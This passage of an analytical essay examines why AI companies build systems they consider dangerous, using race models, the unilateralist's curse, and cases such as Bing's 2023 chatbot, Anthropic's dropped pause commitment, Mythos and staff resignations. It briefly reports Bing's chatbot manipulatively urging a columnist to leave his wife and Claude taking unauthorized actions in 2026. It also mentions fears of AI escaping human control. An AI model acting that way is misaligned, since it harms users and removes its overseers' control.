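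All three motives may have mattered, and none is disruption-seeking in the strict sense. Provocation comes closest, but a person can enjoy shocking others without wanting institutions to collapse. The reports from xAI are therefore fairly good evidence that a powerful leader's tastes can weaken a company's safeguards, though they are poor evidence that this leader wanted upheaval.

Internal records could separate the motives. The table shows what each would predict if it were the main influence on Musk's decisions.

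| Situation in the records | Liking for provocation | Opposition to speech limits | Haste to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests show that a cruder Grok loses users | Keeps it crude | Drops the crude jokes but keeps the limits loose | Makes it more polite |
| Staff propose a filter that only stops edits to photos of real people | Resists if it spoils the joke | Resists if the images are legal | Accepts if it costs no time or users |
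| Staff ask for two more weeks to test for help with bioweapons | No strong objection | No strong objection, since a test restricts nobody's speech | Resists unless rivals are waiting too |

The most useful documents would be the group chat in which staff decided what to release, the drafts of Grok's instructions with the names of those who changed them, and any replies Musk wrote to the warnings about illegal images. For the Kim case, a court would also need the safety directives that Musk allegedly gave Ba, and any evidence that Musk checked whether Ba had followed them. If the Kim, Virginia or Oregon lawsuits go to trial, lawyers may be able to obtain these records and question Musk about them under oath.

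## Rivalry, money and fear of worse developers as other explanations

xAI's haste to catch up is one form of a pressure that every frontier developer faces. Leaders with no taste for upheaval may still build a system they consider far too dangerous if they expect a rival to build a worse one.

### A dangerous system or a worse rival

Suppose two companies could build the same powerful system, and only one of them will. The first company values success at 1 and a disaster at −99, so without a rival it would accept a disaster risk of up to 1%. It puts the chance of disaster at 5% for its own version and 6% for its rival's. If the rival builds the system, the first company gains nothing from success but suffers fully from a disaster.

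Building is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99, or −4.0. Abstaining is worth −0.06 × 99, or −5.94, times the probability that the rival builds. The company therefore builds if it thinks the rival is more than about 67% likely to build, even though a 5% risk is five times what it would accept if it had no rival.

This example mixes fear of the rival with a wish for profit, because the company gets nothing from the rival's success. A company that cared only about the public would value new cures equally whoever produced them. For that company, the rival's version is worth 0.94 − 5.94, or −5.0, so it builds only if it thinks the rival is more than 80% likely to build. The table shows how sure each kind of company must be that its rival will build before it will build a system with a 5% risk itself.

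| Rival's risk | Company that profits only from its own success | Company that values either company's success |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 90% | Never builds |
| 6% | 67% | 80% |
| 10% | 40% | 44% |
| 20% | 20% | 21% |

A public-minded company and a profit-seeking one behave almost identically when a rival looks much more dangerous, so outsiders can't easily tell whether fear of the rival or desire for profit is driving them. They differ most when the rival is slightly safer, because the public-minded company then stands aside while the profit-seeking one may still build. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, but its leaders may not think Anthropic is safer or close enough for the promise to apply.

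The result also assumes that only one company builds. If both do, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10.7%, and building is worth −9.7 to the company even if it keeps its full gain, which is worse than the −5.94 it gets by abstaining. If the rival is certain to build anyway, the company is justified in joining only if its presence cuts the rival's risk from 6% to about 2%. Frontier AI looks more like this case, since no developer's launch has yet stopped the others from building.

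### How a race makes cautious teams careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first powerful AI in which no team wants a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

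Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Another team's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at a cost of ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

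s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. The table shows the model's chance of a disaster when μ = 2.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

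In this model, five teams that all dread a disaster can still cause one more often than not. The danger rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other's capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take fewer precautions because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is of the second team.

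A company that expects its rival to misuse a working AI has high enmity (e), even if the company has generous motives and does not dislike the rival. In this model, a sincere fear of worse developers makes a team cut safety just as hatred would.

Real companies probably face less pressure than the teams in the model. In the model, there is a single winner and safety always slows a team down, whereas some real customers will pay for a safer product. The teams in the model also have no way to make an agreement.

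### The most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement between well-meaning people can also create danger, even without a race. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several actors who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, but each has to estimate whether the action would help or harm. It happens if any one of them acts, so the outcome depends on whoever has the most favorable estimate.

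They gave the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Suppose releasing an AI system has a true value of −1, and each developer's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer will wrongly judge the release worthwhile 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

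A desire for upheaval would make this problem worse, even if only one company's leader had it. If one of the five developers also values upheaval at 1 and the other four have ordinary motives, the chance of a release rises from 58% to 75%.

A rational actor can correct for the curse by asking what the action is likely to be worth if everyone else has decided against it. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, each of four actors should proceed only if their own estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend deferring to laws or group decisions. The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* says they conceded in a later version that history does not clearly support this advice. Some valuable reforms and discoveries began with people who ignored the majority.

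The curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's cooperation. A voluntary pause in AI development fails if one leading company refuses to join, so the company that sees the least value in pausing decides for all of them.

AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so their errors are less independent than the model assumes. The curse best explains why a company that sincerely doubts the danger would build AI. It is less useful for explaining Anthropic, whose leaders say the danger is serious and build it anyway.

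### Microsoft and Bing in 2023

Microsoft clearly hurried to launch a chatbot in its Bing search engine for commercial reasons. It presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Google had about 90% of the search market at the time, and Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

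Within days, users were posting the chatbot's hostile and bizarre replies. It told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On February 17, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, saying that long ones could confuse the system.

Microsoft behaved like a weaker team in the race model. It had only a small share of search and could gain a large one, while Google had more to lose from an embarrassing chatbot and had not released its own to the general public. After ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot came out, Google hurried too and opened Bard to users that March.

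Nadella evidently enjoyed unsettling Google, but he did it to win its customers. The damage was also slight and easy to correct. Competitive pressure might lead a company to risk releasing an embarrassing chatbot without leading it to risk people's lives.

### Anthropic's founding argument

Anthropic is the best test of whether fear can lead a company to take large risks, because its leaders have warned about AI for years and express no liking for upheaval. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei says they believed a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

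Anthropic was supposed to do this through a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits who turned down other companies to tell those companies which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages.

This argument doesn't require Anthropic to stop its rivals from building. But in the two-company example, Anthropic's influence would have to cut the rival's risk by about two-thirds to make up for the danger of a second system. Amodei acknowledges part of the difficulty when he says that being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but "also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record supports its strategy, though nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the company.

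In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast would be reckless. His hope for cures, which first drew him to AI, is therefore another reason for him to build it, separate from fear of rivals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) argues that money explains more. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about. The company was preparing to sell shares and was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that new technologies generally develop in whatever direction makes money, and concludes that companies should not regulate themselves.

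Commercial and public-spirited explanations can both be true. Anthropic needs money to stay at the frontier, and it was founded on the argument that staying there serves the public. An executive who believes that argument will seldom have to choose between the mission and the revenue, so it is hard to know which matters more to them.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, seemed to settle that choice in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer implied the company would pause alone.

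The old promise had exceptions. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without similar protections. But many readers took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

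Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy change, gave a fuller defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy seemed to require protection against hacking by governments once models reached the next danger level, which the company's leaders thought could happen within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

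He also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed the line could have badly damaged the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, his account is insider evidence that commercial consequences can influence a safety assessment before anyone decides whether to release a model.

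Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone would be safer if the companies slowed down together, but any company that slows alone loses. The two-company example works this way if both companies estimate a 5% risk for their own systems. Each would prefer neither company building (worth 0) to building (worth −4.0), so both should welcome an agreement.

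Karnofsky disagrees that this describes AI in 2026. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If one of them puts its own risk at 0.5%, building is worth +0.5 to it even if everyone else stops, so it has no reason to join an agreement. If Karnofsky is right, only a government could make such a company stop.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. GovAI's researchers feared that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that it would pause, and on balance they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They added that if Anthropic believes companies can't solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation.

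Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic later that year were too short to clearly refute him, but they show that a company can stop some work for weeks and remain at the frontier.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back a product it could have sold. On April 7, 2026, it revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and it gave the model only to selected organizations so they could repair their systems first. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

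The race model predicts this kind of caution from a company with a clear lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic could wait two months with less fear that a rival would overtake it.

A leader who wanted upheaval would have had little reason to help potential victims prepare, but one who wanted money might have helped them, because a release that aided criminals could have ruined the company's reputation and the restriction attracted a lot of publicity.

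Restricting sales also did not require Anthropic to slow its research. On June 4, it disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code, and it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. A company can withhold a model from customers while its engineers use related models to build the next one. The restriction on Mythos is therefore better evidence that Anthropic is cautious about releases than that it is willing to fall behind.

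### The MisAnthropic Statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market debut. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The signers also say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

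According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the Center charged that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Anthropic changed its pause policy openly, though the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The lobbying charge is harder to assess because Anthropic also gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI rules, but a company can favor regulation in general and still try to weaken a particular bill.

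Amodei says in his essays that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. However, he does not say what level of risk would make it stop, and the February change removed the clearest public test.

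The signers included Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, and Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for a pause. They want opposite things from AI developers, but both fear concentrated power. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, described the danger as "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Hendrycks advises xAI, a competitor, but the Center's charges do not depend on his motives.

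This is an accusation of ambition and self-deception. Even Anthropic's harshest organized critics did not say that it wanted upheaval for its own sake.

### Why worried staff keep building

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, prompted two of his colleagues to explain publicly why people build something they fear. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

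Coxon's description contradicts Amodei's claim that Anthropic is not simply trying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have known some teams better than others, but he was familiar with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right about the difference between them, underestimating the danger explains more at OpenAI, and fear of worse developers explains more at Anthropic.

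Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control. His figure covers AI from every developer, so it does not measure the risk that Anthropic adds.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that senior employees tended to be the most worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and did not suggest that his colleagues enjoyed the danger.

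Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) notes that some critics dismiss such warnings as a way to make AI look powerful and raise companies' valuations. That explanation fits Coxon poorly, because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He still had a stake in OpenAI, but he had criticized that company too.

Coxon told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. In the two-company example, even a company with entirely good intentions can overestimate its rival's risk. If it puts that risk at 10% when it is really 6%, it will build once it thinks the rival is 40% likely to build, instead of 67%.

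### When "others would do it anyway" is an excuse

Every developer can claim that a worse one would take its place. If two companies each estimate the risk from their own work at 5% and from the other's at 6%, at least one of them is wrong, but both may build. Each company then sees the other's progress as proof that its own fear was justified.

Fear of worse developers is one reason people have started AI companies. Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he feared Google's attitude to AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more carefully. Each new company added a competitor. In the race model, going from two teams to five at an enmity of 1 raises the danger from 0% to 60% when nobody knows the teams' capabilities.

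Governments make the same argument about other countries. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China's choice may depend partly on what the United States offers, though Bessent treated it as fixed. Amodei wants the two countries to coordinate on safety, and he welcomed American steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

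A company that sincerely fears worse developers should support rules that bind all developers, lower its estimate of the threat when rivals slow down, and say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's record is mixed. It called for a worldwide pause mechanism and committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company before any competitor was required to. But it withdrew its advance commitment to pause, and in August 2026 it paused some training only after Claude took unauthorized actions.

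### Different care under similar pressure

Rivalry also can't explain why companies under similar pressure take different precautions. The race model accounts for some of the difference, because xAI was behind and weaker teams have more reason to cut safety. But it doesn't explain why most of xAI's competitors kept their limits on image editing. Google and Microsoft also responded differently to the arrival of chatbots, though Google's larger business gave it more to protect.

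In the race model, two teams with the same capability, information and enmity choose the same safety level. If real companies in the same position choose differently, their leaders must differ in how dangerous they think AI is, how much they mind losing, or what else they want. They might want disruption, but they might also want fewer limits on speech, as at xAI, or cures for diseases, as at Anthropic.

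A taste for upheaval could also add to the effect of rivalry. If the company in the two-company example values upheaval at 1, whoever causes it, building is worth −3.0 to the company and the rival's version is worth −4.94. The company then builds if it thinks the rival is more than 61% likely to build, compared with 67% without the taste for upheaval. If it values upheaval at 4, it builds however unlikely the rival is to do so. A mild taste for upheaval therefore changes few decisions in an intense race, since fear of the rival is usually enough to make a company build, but a strong taste would lead it to build even without a rival.

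One such leader could also affect more cautious companies. If a single developer would build no matter what the others did, the others would be right to fear that someone else will go ahead. They might then take risks they would otherwise refuse, even though none of them wanted upheaval.
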